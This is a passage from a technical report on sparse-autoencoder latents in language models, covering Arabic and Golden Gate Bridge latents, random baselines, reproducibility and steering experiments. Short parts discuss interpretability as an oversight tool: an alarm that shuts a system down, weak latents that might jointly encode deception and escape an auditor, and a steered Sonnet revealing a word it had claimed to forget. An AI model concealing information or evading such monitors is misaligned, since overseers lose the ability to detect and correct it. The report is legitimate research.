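Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job depends on how one treats weak activations. For example, the Titanic neuron also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about voyages in general. Whether that counts as one job is partly a matter of taste, and the same is true of latents.

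On this account, A/neurons/489 in the one-layer model might be an ordinary broad neuron for foreign text. That would make the neuron easier to understand, but its activation alone still wouldn't distinguish Arabic from Hebrew. That would require combining it with other neurons, and the latent's direction specifies one such combination. Cammarata could therefore be right about neurons even if the latent, A/1/3450, isn't one. The citations-and-Korean neuron is harder to describe in terms of a single broad concept.

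Shone and Dunlap give another reason why someone might overlook a meaningful neuron. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in two unrelated settings, when the text concerns the hacking program John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of the text that activates this neuron doesn't mention John. Comparing only activations would miss what the two cases have in common. But Bricken and colleagues also compared the Arabic latent's effects on the output with a neuron's, and the two did not match.

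How useful neurons are also depends on how many one has to read. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts of a Qwen model that handled each token, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, or around 4,600 for each of the largest model's 62 layers.

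Fewer than 300 latents per token were active in the Sonnet dictionaries. The neuron and latent counts aren't directly comparable, because the dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained and the models differ. Arora and colleagues found neurons as sparse as latents when they traced the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviours, which is a narrower task than preserving all of the network's predictions. A neuron can be easy to describe even if thousands of others contribute to the same token.

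The argument may also apply differently to the two sets of latents in this report. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, the case for a dictionary is weaker for the Arabic latent, which came from neuron outputs, than for the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which came from the residual stream. A residual-stream latent can also combine the outputs of interpretable neurons in several layers. Its low correlation with each of them would then not be evidence that any of them was hard to interpret.

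A neuron need not match a latent exactly to be useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. "Invisible" is therefore too strong as a general description of what dictionaries find. The Arabic latent was invisible only in the sense that reading the small model's neurons one at a time, mainly through the examples that activate each most strongly, would not have revealed it.

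### Networks and dictionaries with random parts

A dictionary could also have meaningful latents when trained on a network that had learned nothing, because even a random network gives each token a consistent vector, and real text has strong regularities in which tokens occur together. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained transformer and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled network. Shuffling preserves the distribution of the weights but destroys the structure learned in training.

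Many of the new latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as code, and the team found no interpretations of them that made much sense. The team concluded that training creates richer structure than the token distribution alone does.

The byte \xd8 begins only characters in the Arabic block, so a single-token latent for it would be almost perfectly specific to Arabic script, even in a random network. High specificity therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything about the script. A/1/3450 is harder to explain this way, because it is active on many different tokens, including final bytes that also occur in other scripts.

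Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, that a common automated test cannot reliably distinguish trained networks from random ones. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each sampled latent, then used the label to judge which tokens in a set of passages had been marked correctly.

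For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. To check the test itself, the researchers also gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, and the scores fell nearly to chance. Random versions of the smallest models, however, scored relatively poorly, which agrees with the 2023 result for a one-layer transformer.

A label scores well on the test if it predicts where a latent is active, and "the token 'span'" does that very well. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract, but stayed low in random models.

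In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and randomized parts of the dictionary rather than the model. In one version they fixed the latents' directions at random values, and in another they did the same with the encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent is active. A "soft-frozen" version let the directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above.

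The best of these baselines came close to fully trained dictionaries. They scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, where the trained dictionaries scored 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for identifying a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing facts. Some of the baselines' latents had abstract labels, such as words expressing kindness.

The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to a random starting point, so each latent has considerable freedom to learn. The strictly frozen versions did worse, explaining about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained dictionary. The editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62 when the directions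 were fixed.

The concept and editing tests also differ from an investigation of one latent. The concept test picks the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept, so some will fit by luck. The editing test trains a mask that selects which latents to swap between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. A good editing score measures the combined effect of the selected latents and doesn't show that any one of them has a clean effect.

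| Finding about a latent | Network with random weights | Trained network, partly random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| A clear label fits its activity | Common, mainly for single tokens | Common |
| Varied tokens with a shared meaning activate it | Less common | Found |
| It has a sensible effect on predictions | Impossible, since the predictions are meaningless | Shown for groups of latents |

The Arabic latent's specificity correctly measures when it is active, but doesn't by itself show that training produced the latent or that the latent is a natural unit of the model. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic, which is strong evidence against the untrained-network explanation. It is weaker evidence that this particular direction is special, since other directions in a trained network may also carry useful information about Arabic.

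A more direct control would be to search a dictionary with a frozen random encoder for its best Arabic latent and repeat the measurements. If 98% of that latent's high activations were also on Arabic text, and ablating it had a similar effect, the original results would be weak evidence that learning a dictionary helps. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

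### Matches in a second model

To check whether a latent was an accident of training, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary for their second transformer, B, on different tokens. For each latent from A, they looked for the latent in B's dictionary whose activations correlated best with it.

| Latent in A | Best match in B | Correlation of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script, A/1/3450 | B/1/1334 | 0.91 |
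| DNA, A/1/2937 | B/1/3680 | 0.92 |
| Base64, A/1/2357 | B/1/2165 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew, A/1/416 | B/1/1901 | 0.92 |

The median for the whole dictionary was 0.72, so these four latents are more reproducible than a typical one. The median for neurons was 0.46. Latents with poor matches may reflect a real difference between the two models, or the dictionaries may have split the same concept differently.

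The activations match much better than the logit weights, which had a correlation of only 0.23 for Arabic. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose 0.3% of the vocabulary is Arabic, all other tokens have random interference weights that are unrelated between the models, and the Arabic weights lie ten standard deviations higher in both. The correlation is then about

(0.003 × 10²) / (0.003 × 10² + 1) = 0.23

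The two latents would agree completely about which tokens to promote, but the correlation gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, and nearly all of them are noise. (The share and the distance are invented.)

For the PLOS ONE pair, only the full stop has a high weight in both models. If it were the only such token among 50,000, the same formula would give about 0.002, so chance alone could easily make the measured correlation negative. When Bricken and colleagues counted only effects on the tokens that actually came next, latents active on the same text generally also helped predict the same tokens.

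A match between A and B is good evidence that the latent isn't an accident of one training run, but weak evidence that it is more than a pattern in the data. Both models were trained on the Pile, in which at least one token in 10,000 is an abbreviation for a PLOS journal. Two models trained on it could easily both learn to predict the full stop in such citations, while models trained on other text might not. Even two random networks should have closely matching latents for the token "span". The second model and the random-weight controls therefore test different things, and neither can replace the other.

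Some latents also resemble units in less similar models. Anthropic had previously found neurons for base64, hexadecimal and text in capitals in one-layer models that used a different activation function, one designed to make neurons easier to interpret. This suggests that base64 is a useful category for such models in general. It also shows that whether a concept has its own neuron can depend on the model's design, so transformer A lacks a base64 neuron because of how that model works, rather than because of anything about base64.

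### Reproducing latents within one model

One can train another dictionary on the same activations without a second language model. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. They paired latents one to one, once by encoder weights and once by direction, and counted a strict match only when both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

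For one kind of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, strict matches rose from 2% of latents at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. For a standard ReLU dictionary, the kind that Bricken and colleagues used, they rose from 28% to 47%. Yet the smaller dictionaries often already preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. A dictionary's good overall performance is therefore weak evidence that a particular latent would appear again.

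Latents matched with only moderate similarity can respond to different things. In one such pair, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a pair with high similarity, both latents responded to comparative adjectives. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever researchers treat individual latents as scientific objects.

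These percentages don't contradict the 2023 median of 0.72, because Bricken and colleagues compared activations, let several latents share the same best match and trained on 8 billion tokens. They had to compare activations because the neurons of two separately trained models don't correspond, so directions in the two models can't be compared entry by entry.

More data may not be enough. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different latents. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and tend to lie in small subspaces that do reappear. Two dictionaries might then describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. A latent that fails to reappear could therefore belong to a reproducible group,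 but the investigator would have no good reason to single it out.

The Arabic, DNA, Hebrew and base64 latents each have a close match, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on the dictionary's average. Templeton and colleagues did not require such a match for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Training a second Claude 3 Sonnet would be extremely expensive, but training a second dictionary on the existing model would at least show whether the latent depends on the dictionary's random initialization.

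## Specificity without an exact test: the Golden Gate Bridge latent

An exact proxy was possible for Arabic, DNA and base64 because each has a fixed set of characters, but a landmark has no such set. A formula based on characters would miss a traveller's description of driving north from San Francisco between two orange towers that never names the Golden Gate Bridge. It would also wrongly count mentions of the park and the strait that have "Golden Gate" in their names.

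For the bridge latent, 34M/31164353, Templeton and colleagues therefore asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger language model than the Claude 3 Sonnet they were studying, to rate how well the latent's label matched the text that activated it.

### The rubric

Opus scored each activation from 0 to 3. The examples in the table are invented, and the activating word is in quotation marks.

| Score | How the label relates to the text | Example for the bridge latent |
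|---|---|---|
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the activating text | "Bridge" in the full name of the Golden Gate Bridge |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the activating text, or related to the words nearby | "Alcatraz" in a list of San Francisco sights |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to a more distant part of the passage | "lunch" in a travel diary that mentioned the bridge several sentences earlier |
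| 0 | It is irrelevant to the whole passage, compared with ordinary internet text | "oven" in a bread recipe |

Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each of the four closely studied latents, all from the dictionaries' training text. The team checked some of the ratings by hand, then plotted how often each score occurred at each level of activation. The sample contained only tokens on which the latent was active, so the ratings measure specificity, not sensitivity.

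The rubric can record a partial match, whereas a yes-or-no proxy would count "Alcatraz" and "oven" as equally wrong. But a proxy scores text independently of the latent, while Opus was given the label together with the activating text and may have been inclined to find a connection. When the team applied the same rubric to randomly chosen latents and neurons, the latents scored significantly higher. Opus therefore did not simply approve every label, which suggests that any such bias was not a general problem.

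In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticize the practice of having language models both write and grade labels. No latent comes with a correct label to check against, different models often write contradictory labels for the same latent, and different scoring methods can disagree about the same label. A low score can mean either that the latent is incoherent or that the label misses what its examples share. Kim and colleagues propose comparing several labels and scores for each latent and having people inspect the doubtful cases. This criticism applies less to the bridge study, because researchers proposed the label and checked some of the ratings, but they still had to work out why some activations scored low.

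A thousand activations is also a small sample for studying the strongest ones. If the sample was random and a tenth of the activations counted as strong, Opus rated only about 100 strong examples. Even if all 100 fitted the label, the true share of strong activations that don't fit it could be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

### What activates the latent

Essentially all of the strongest activations of 34M/31164353 are on references to the bridge, and Opus rated them highly consistent with the label. The ratings fall as activation weakens. Weak activations occur on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, and monuments and tourist attractions elsewhere.

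Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. As with the Arabic latent, the cause may be the model's uncertainty about whether the concept is present, or the autoencoder may separate concepts imperfectly. The latent might also represent a graded category, with the bridge as its central example and Alcatraz as a distant one. Or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that is mainly visible at low activations.

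Another possibility is interference between directions that are not exactly perpendicular. Suppose a passage about Alcatraz contributes an Alcatraz direction with strength 10, and this direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the bridge latent's encoder weights, which have length 1. It then adds 3 to the sum inside the bridge latent's ReLU. If the latent's constant is −2 and nothing else contributes, the latent has an activation of 1, although the passage doesn't mention the bridge. A passage whose direction matched the encoder weights exactly, with the same strength, would produce an activation of 8. (These numbers are invented.)

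The arrangement of the dictionary makes this plausible. The team ranked other latents by the cosine similarity between their directions and the bridge latent's. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park at the bridge's southern end, were close by. Those for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County were further away, and those for tourist regions such as the Isle of Skye were further still. In its announcement of the paper, Anthropic also lists nearby latents for the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, Alfred Hitchcock's film set in San Francisco. But similar directions don't distinguish interference from a graded category, because a model could place related concepts close together for either reason.

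The bridge latent is also only one of many that are active when the model reads the bridge's name. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", Templeton and colleagues found that these five had the highest activations:

| Rank | Latent | What activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34M/31164353 | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| 2 | 34M/17589304 | The word "bridge" in several languages, such as Russian "мосту" |
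| 3 | 34M/26596740 | Words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate" |
| 4 | 34M/21213725 | "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, such as "Königin-Luise-Brücke" |
| 5 | 34M/27724527 | Names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square |

This one word therefore activates latents for a particular bridge, words meaning "bridge", "Golden Gate" phrases, names of bridges and names of landmarks. The other labels are also possible explanations of the top latent, 34M/31164353. If it responded only to the phrase "Golden Gate", it would duplicate the third latent. Testing that requires references to the bridge that don't use the English words.

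### Images and other languages

Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, and the latent responds to pictures of the bridge even though the team trained the dictionaries only on activations from text. This is strong evidence against the view that the latent detects only the phrase, and it suggests that the model represents the written name and the picture partly along the same direction.

Some latents activate on almost any image, so the team removed those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Among the rest, the bridge latent activated most strongly on a picture of the bridge. The next two respond to descriptions of places and things in San Francisco and to the city's phone numbers, and the fourth responds to descriptions of landmarks and nature trails. The team chose its example images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so they show that the latent can respond to pictures but not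 how reliably it does.

The other check used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. The team deleted any English in parentheses so that the latent could not be responding to the bridge's English name. In every example shown, the bridge latent was strongly active and had the highest average activation of any latent in the dictionary.

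Templeton and colleagues call this only "a basic check" of sensitivity, because they lacked an unbiased sample of text. An encyclopedia's opening sentence is close to the easiest case, because it names the bridge, describes it and gives its location. A passing mention in a novel could be much harder to detect. Six successes are also weak statistical evidence. Even if the sentences had been a random sample of text about the bridge, a latent that responded to only 61% of such texts would have a 5% chance of responding to all six.

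They also point out that a label may be too broad for a fair test, like the web-development label discussed earlier. Tian and colleagues had a similar problem in their own test. When they added an automated description of a latent to the instructions for writing new passages, the passages were less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many descriptions were too general. They found a correlation of only 0.24 between sensitivity and an automated interpretability score.

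Anthropic's later snippet test included too few mentions of the bridge to establish the latent's sensitivity, which is still largely unknown. But the image and language checks make it unlikely that the latent responds only to an English phrase.

### The objection from the median activation

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the latent's name is misleading. Its author accepts that very strong activations correspond to the bridge, but estimates by eye from the published graph that the label fits only the strongest activations, fewer than 10% of the total. Opus's rating for the median piece of text where the latent is active was "irrelevant". Naming the latent after the bridge is then like calling water "the drowning liquid", because the name describes only an extreme case.

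If the estimate is right, it also means that a graded category can explain at most half of the activations. Under the rubric, text about Alcatraz or another suspension bridge should score at least 1, because it is at least vaguely related to the Golden Gate Bridge. A median score of 0 would mean that at least half of the activations are on text without even a vague connection.

The team's display of examples makes weak activations easy to overlook. Apart from the strongest examples, the team sampled text from equal-width intervals between zero and the maximum activation. If the maximum were 10 and 90% of activations were below 1, sampling equally from ten intervals would draw nine-tenths of the examples from the strongest 10% of activations. The post suggests printing each interval's share of all activations next to its examples.

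A low share of relevant text among a latent's activations can still be far above the base rate, as with the Arabic latent's weak activations. But the low share matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the latent as an alarm. The post's example is a rule that shuts down an AI system whenever its code-error latent is active. If most of that latent's activations have nothing to do with code errors, most shutdowns will be mistakes.

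A broader label also leaves out fewer of a latent's activations. The tourist-attraction latent, 1M/887839, responds to the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel as well as the Golden Gate Bridge, and its label covers all three. If the bridge latent's label were "San Francisco landmarks, especially the Golden Gate Bridge", its activations on Alcatraz would score higher without any change in the latent. Still, no reasonable broadening of the label would cover text unrelated to landmarks, bridges or San Francisco.

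The transit-infrastructure latent, 1M/3, shows how hard it can be to decide what is irrelevant. It responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. It also activates weakly on repair instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. A rater with the label "transit infrastructure" could reasonably score these instructions 0. Templeton and colleagues instead count them as a generalization of the core concept, perhaps because both involve a passage from one side to the other. This may be correct, but such explanations are easy to find after seeing the examples.

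### Counting activations or weighting them

Templeton and colleagues are not very concerned about the weak activations, because they expect the largest ones to affect the model's behaviour most. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who had worked with its author, similarly noted that removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones, though it does some harm. The commenter therefore suggested weighting the bridge latent's activations by their size, as Bricken and colleagues had done for the Arabic latent.

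An invented example shows how much this could change the result. Suppose the latent is active on 1,000 tokens. Its activation is 9 on 100 of them, all about the bridge, and 0.4 on the other 900, none of which are about the bridge.

| Measure | Bridge tokens | Other tokens | Share from the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Total activation | 900 | 360 | 71% |
| Total squared activation | 8,100 | 144 | 98% |

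The median token is unrelated to the bridge, as the post's author says, but the bridge accounts for most of the activation. The last row matters for reconstruction because removing a latent moves the rebuilt vector by a squared distance equal to the squared activation. The result depends on how weak the weak activations are. If they averaged 1 instead of 0.4, each group would contribute 900, and the bridge's share of the total activation would fall to 50%. Nobody in the exchange calculated the weighted share for the real latent.

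None of these measures shows how much the latent affects the output. For a small change, that effect is roughly the activation multiplied by how strongly the output depends on the latent's direction at that point in the text, and this dependence can vary a lot. On two prompts where Templeton and colleagues ablated every active latent, the size of the effect had a correlation of only 0.12 with activation, but about 0.81 with an estimate that included both factors. On a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects.

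Those correlations compare different latents, but the dispute is about strong and weak activations of the same latent. So a strong activation of the bridge latent could still usually matter more than a weak one. Forcing the latent to ten times its maximum makes Sonnet claim to be the bridge, but this doesn't measure what the latent does at a hundredth of its maximum.

### What weak activations might be used for

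The commenter who recommended weighting also thought poorly understood weak activations were a real problem, because later parts of the model might use them. Suppose a later component becomes active when the bridge latent and a positive-sentiment latent add up to more than 5. If the bridge latent is at 9, we can explain the component's activity, because the text is about the bridge. If the bridge latent is at 0.5 and the sentiment latent is at 4.8, the component is also active, but only because a bridge activation we can't explain pushes the sum past 5.

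The same concern applies to ablation. If weak activations of a code-error latent help with other tasks, removing the latent would also hurt performance on those tasks. The commenter also suggested that several latents, all weakly active at once, might together represent something like deception, which an auditor who looked only at strong activations would miss.

Later work suggests that weak activations can contain information needed for reconstruction. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries whose activations could only be 0 or 1, which removed the difference between weak and strong activations. They worked mainly with transcoders on SmolLM2-135M, a small open model. In one of their ordinary transcoders, a latent responded to documentation text inside Python code in the top 70% of its activation range, but to varied, unrelated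 text below that.

The average binary latent was at least as easy to interpret as the average ordinary one, but the binary dictionaries preserved the model's predictions less well. They also contained more latents that were active very often and had no clear meaning. In one layer, the most frequent binary latent was active on over half of all tokens, while no ordinary latent was active on more than 10%. When the researchers weighted latents by how often they were active, the ordinary dictionaries scored slightly better on interpretability.

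Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information normally stored in weak activations had moved into these frequent latents. If they are right, weak activations are not only noise. But the experiment doesn't isolate weak activations, because forcing every activation to 0 or 1 also erases the difference between strong and very strong ones. Templeton and colleagues observed that setting small activations to zero could improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. This suggests that some small activations are dispensable, though a small reconstruction error could still affect the model's later layers.

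In the comments, the LessWrong post's author proposed a practical compromise: ignoring every activation below about half of a latent's maximum. The remaining labels would be much more reliable, but many tokens might have no latent left to describe them. In the post, the author therefore asks how often a token has at least one latent above a given fraction of that latent's maximum, as the fraction rises from 0 to 1.

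Using the latent as an alarm would also require knowing how many real mentions of the bridge fall below the cutoff. In the invented example, a cutoff of 5 removes all 900 false alarms, but the example doesn't specify how many mentions activate the latent weakly or not at all. The post proposes searching a large collection of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the latent's activation at each occurrence. The post describes this as a test of specificity, but it measures sensitivity, and it would show how many of these mentions each cutoff would miss. The test would cover only the easiest mentions to detect, so a latent that often failed it would be a poor detector of the bridge.

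## Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge latent

Opus's ratings describe which text activates the bridge latent, 34M/31164353, but not how the latent affects Claude 3 Sonnet's output. To test this, Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent while Sonnet responded to prompts unrelated to the bridge, then checked whether the replies matched the latent's label.

### Clamping a latent in the middle of a model

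In the one-layer model, the result of pinning a latent largely follows from its logit weights. In Sonnet, half of the layers come after the latent, so researchers have to run those layers to see what a change does. On every token, Templeton and colleagues did the following:

1. They ran the model up to its middle layer and took the residual stream activation x.
2. They computed the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ and its error, e = x − x̂.
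3. They replaced one latent's activation with a chosen value α and rebuilt the reconstruction, leaving every other latent unchanged.
4. They added the error back and ran the remaining layers on the result.

Adding the error back is important because the reconstruction misses up to 35% of the variance. Without it, Sonnet would behave differently even if nobody had changed a latent. With it, everything except the clamped latent cancels out, and the edited activation is

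x′ = x + (α − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

When the bridge latent is inactive on a prompt, clamping it to α only adds α times the latent's direction. The dictionary's other latents don't affect the result, so successful steering is not evidence that they are good.

In the three-number example from the start of the report, x was (3.5, 5.7, 2.4), and the first latent had an activation of 5 and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Clamping this latent to 50 adds 45 times its direction to x, which gives (30.5, 41.7, 2.4). The length of the vector grows from 7.1 to 51.7.

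Templeton and colleagues express α as a multiple of the latent's highest activation on the dictionary's training text. They typically tried values between −10 and 10, with negative values subtracting the direction. At around 100 times the maximum, positive or negative, Sonnet usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. This is likely because layer normalization rescales the longer vector. In the example, rescaling would shrink the rest of the vector's content about sevenfold, and at 100 times the maximum little of the original prompt might be left.

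### What Sonnet wrote

Clamping the bridge latent to 10 times its maximum activation made Sonnet identify itself as the bridge. Sonnet would normally answer a question about its physical form by replying that it was an AI model and had none. In the example Anthropic published, the clamped model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described the bridge as its physical form.

Steering with the transit-infrastructure latent, 1M/3, at 5 times its maximum had a subtler effect. When the user asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge" (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*).

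Other latents needed different strengths. Setting a latent for inner conflict to twice its maximum activation made Sonnet reveal a word it had claimed to have forgotten. With a latent for hatred and slurs set to 20 times its maximum, Sonnet alternated between writing racist text and condemning itself for it.

In the same week in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Sonnet with the bridge latent turned up. The model mentioned the bridge in reply to most queries, even when it was irrelevant. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announcement gives some typical replies. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

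Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor trained it further, and called the edit "a precise, surgical change". The edit is precise in that it changes the activation along only one direction, but it can still be large, because it applies to every token and can push the latent far above its highest activation on ordinary text. Once a reply has mentioned the bridge, even an unclamped model would tend to stay on the subject, so a long story about the bridge is not much stronger evidence of the edit's effect than its first sentence.

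### The argument from steering to meaning

Templeton and colleagues call these results "compelling evidence" that their labels match how the model uses the latents. Anthropic's summary similarly concludes that the latents are not merely correlated with concepts but causally shape behaviour. The argument runs as follows:

1. The researchers labelled the latent using only the text that activates it.
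2. They clamped it on prompts where it was inactive.
3. The model's behaviour then matched the label.
4. So the label also describes what the latent does in the model.

The match between the label and the steered replies is informative because the label was chosen from activations alone, without using those replies, and Sonnet could have talked about almost anything else. A match is less informative when many other labels would fit the same reply. "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" names one particular bridge, so it counts against a broader label such as "San Francisco landmarks". "Walk across the bridge" is much weaker evidence for "transit infrastructure", because a latent for bridges could produce the same reply. Replies about trains and ferries would be better evidence for "transit infrastructure".

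Clamping the latent where it was inactive rules out that the prompt brought up the bridge. But it also puts the model in an unusual state. When Sonnet reads the bridge's name, latents for landmarks, "Golden Gate" phrases and the word "bridge" are active too. When the bridge latent is clamped on a question about groceries, most of these are presumably inactive.

The steered behaviour matches the bridge latent's label convincingly, but the published replies are selected examples, so we can't tell from them how often steering a latent with an equally clear label would fail to produce matching behaviour. Readers also know the label before they see the reply, which makes a loose connection easy to accept. A stricter test would give raters only the steered text and ask them to choose the latent's label from a list of similar ones.

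Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the argument's weakest assumption, that a latent has the same effect at 10 times its maximum as at ordinary values, only stronger.

### Values outside the observed range

Templeton and colleagues found that they typically had to clamp latents outside their observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed only one latent at a time, whereas on real text several related latents would be active together.

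Suppose the bridge latent's maximum is 10 and the bridge's name also activates four related latents at 10. If each of their directions has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the bridge latent's direction, the five latents together contribute 10 + 4 × 5 = 30 along that direction. To reproduce this with the bridge latent alone, one would have to clamp it to 30, or three times its maximum. Explaining a factor of 10 in this way would take 18 related latents. That is possible, since up to 300 latents are active on an average token, but it would require a lot of overlap. (The activations and similarities are invented.)

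If this explanation is right, the large value substitutes for the activity of a whole group of latents. The experiment then shows what the group's shared direction does, but provides less evidence about what the bridge latent contributes by itself.

Che and Li raise the general concern that large edits may activate later parts of the model that it doesn't ordinarily use for the task. Suppose a later component becomes active only when the bridge latent exceeds 20. On ordinary text, where the latent never exceeds 10, the component does nothing. Clamping the latent to 100 switches the component on, and the researchers see an effect that the model never produces by itself.

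The latent for unknown names, which Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025 and Che and Li later tested, made Gemma decline noticeably more questions only when pushed beyond its normal range. The original steering method added a vector about twice as long as the model's whole activation. Che and Li also tested a direction for refusing instructions and found that it did have an effect at natural values, so the weak result for the unknown-name latent is probably not a fault of their test.

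Che and Li also found that the stated strength of an edit can be misleading. A latent's encoder weights and its direction are different vectors, so running the encoder again on the edited activation may return a different value from the one requested. For the unknown-name latent, they had to make the edit about 3.5 times as large to get the value they wanted. If the bridge latent behaved similarly, re-encoding after clamping it to 10 times its maximum would return slightly less than 3 times the maximum. The change to the residual stream would still be the full 10 times, and later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output.

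The steering result is good evidence that Sonnet's later layers treat the latent's direction as representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain why adding the direction produces coherent text about the bridge instead of nonsense. But the result is only weak evidence about how much those layers rely on the latent when the model processes ordinary text about the bridge, such as a guidebook. Templeton and colleagues concede in their abstract that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

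A more direct test would use values the latent takes on ordinary text. It would swap only these values between matched passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and another bridge, then measure how much the model's predictions for each passage shift toward those for the other.

### Repeating the effect with open models

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce the demo with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. In the dictionary for layer 15, Louapre, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, found one clear latent for the Eiffel Tower, number 21576. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77. The first version of the experiment added a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation on every token, with these results:

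| Strength | Multiple of the maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Below about 1 | Almost no change |
| 5 to 10 | About 1 to 2 | More mentions of the tower, but less fluent text |
| Above 10 | Above about 2 | Repetition such as "E E E E" |

The best strength also depended on the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but its business ideas showed no obvious effect. At 11, the business ideas included the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became gibberish.

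Louapre then chose a steering strength of 8.5, the best overall, and tested it on 400 prompts. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The steered model averaged 0.44. The same model without steering averaged 1.67 when a system prompt told it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response.

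An answer with no zeros has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so the average of 0.44 implies that at least 56% of the steered answers scored zero on at least one of the three criteria. By the same reasoning, at most about 17% of the prompted model's answers did.

Clamping the latent to 8.5 instead of adding 8.5 to its activation made the tower appear more reliably without harming fluency. The two methods differ when the latent is already active. If its activation is 4, clamping sets it to 8.5, but adding 8.5 raises it to 12.5, which is in the range that produced repetition. A lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repeated words made the text more fluent.

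Louapre also tested whether steering works better with several latents than with one, which might follow from Templeton and colleagues' explanation for the large values they used. Eight Eiffel Tower latents from four layers worked only marginally better than one. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the latents came from different layers and Louapre optimized their strengths instead of using the values they have together on real text.

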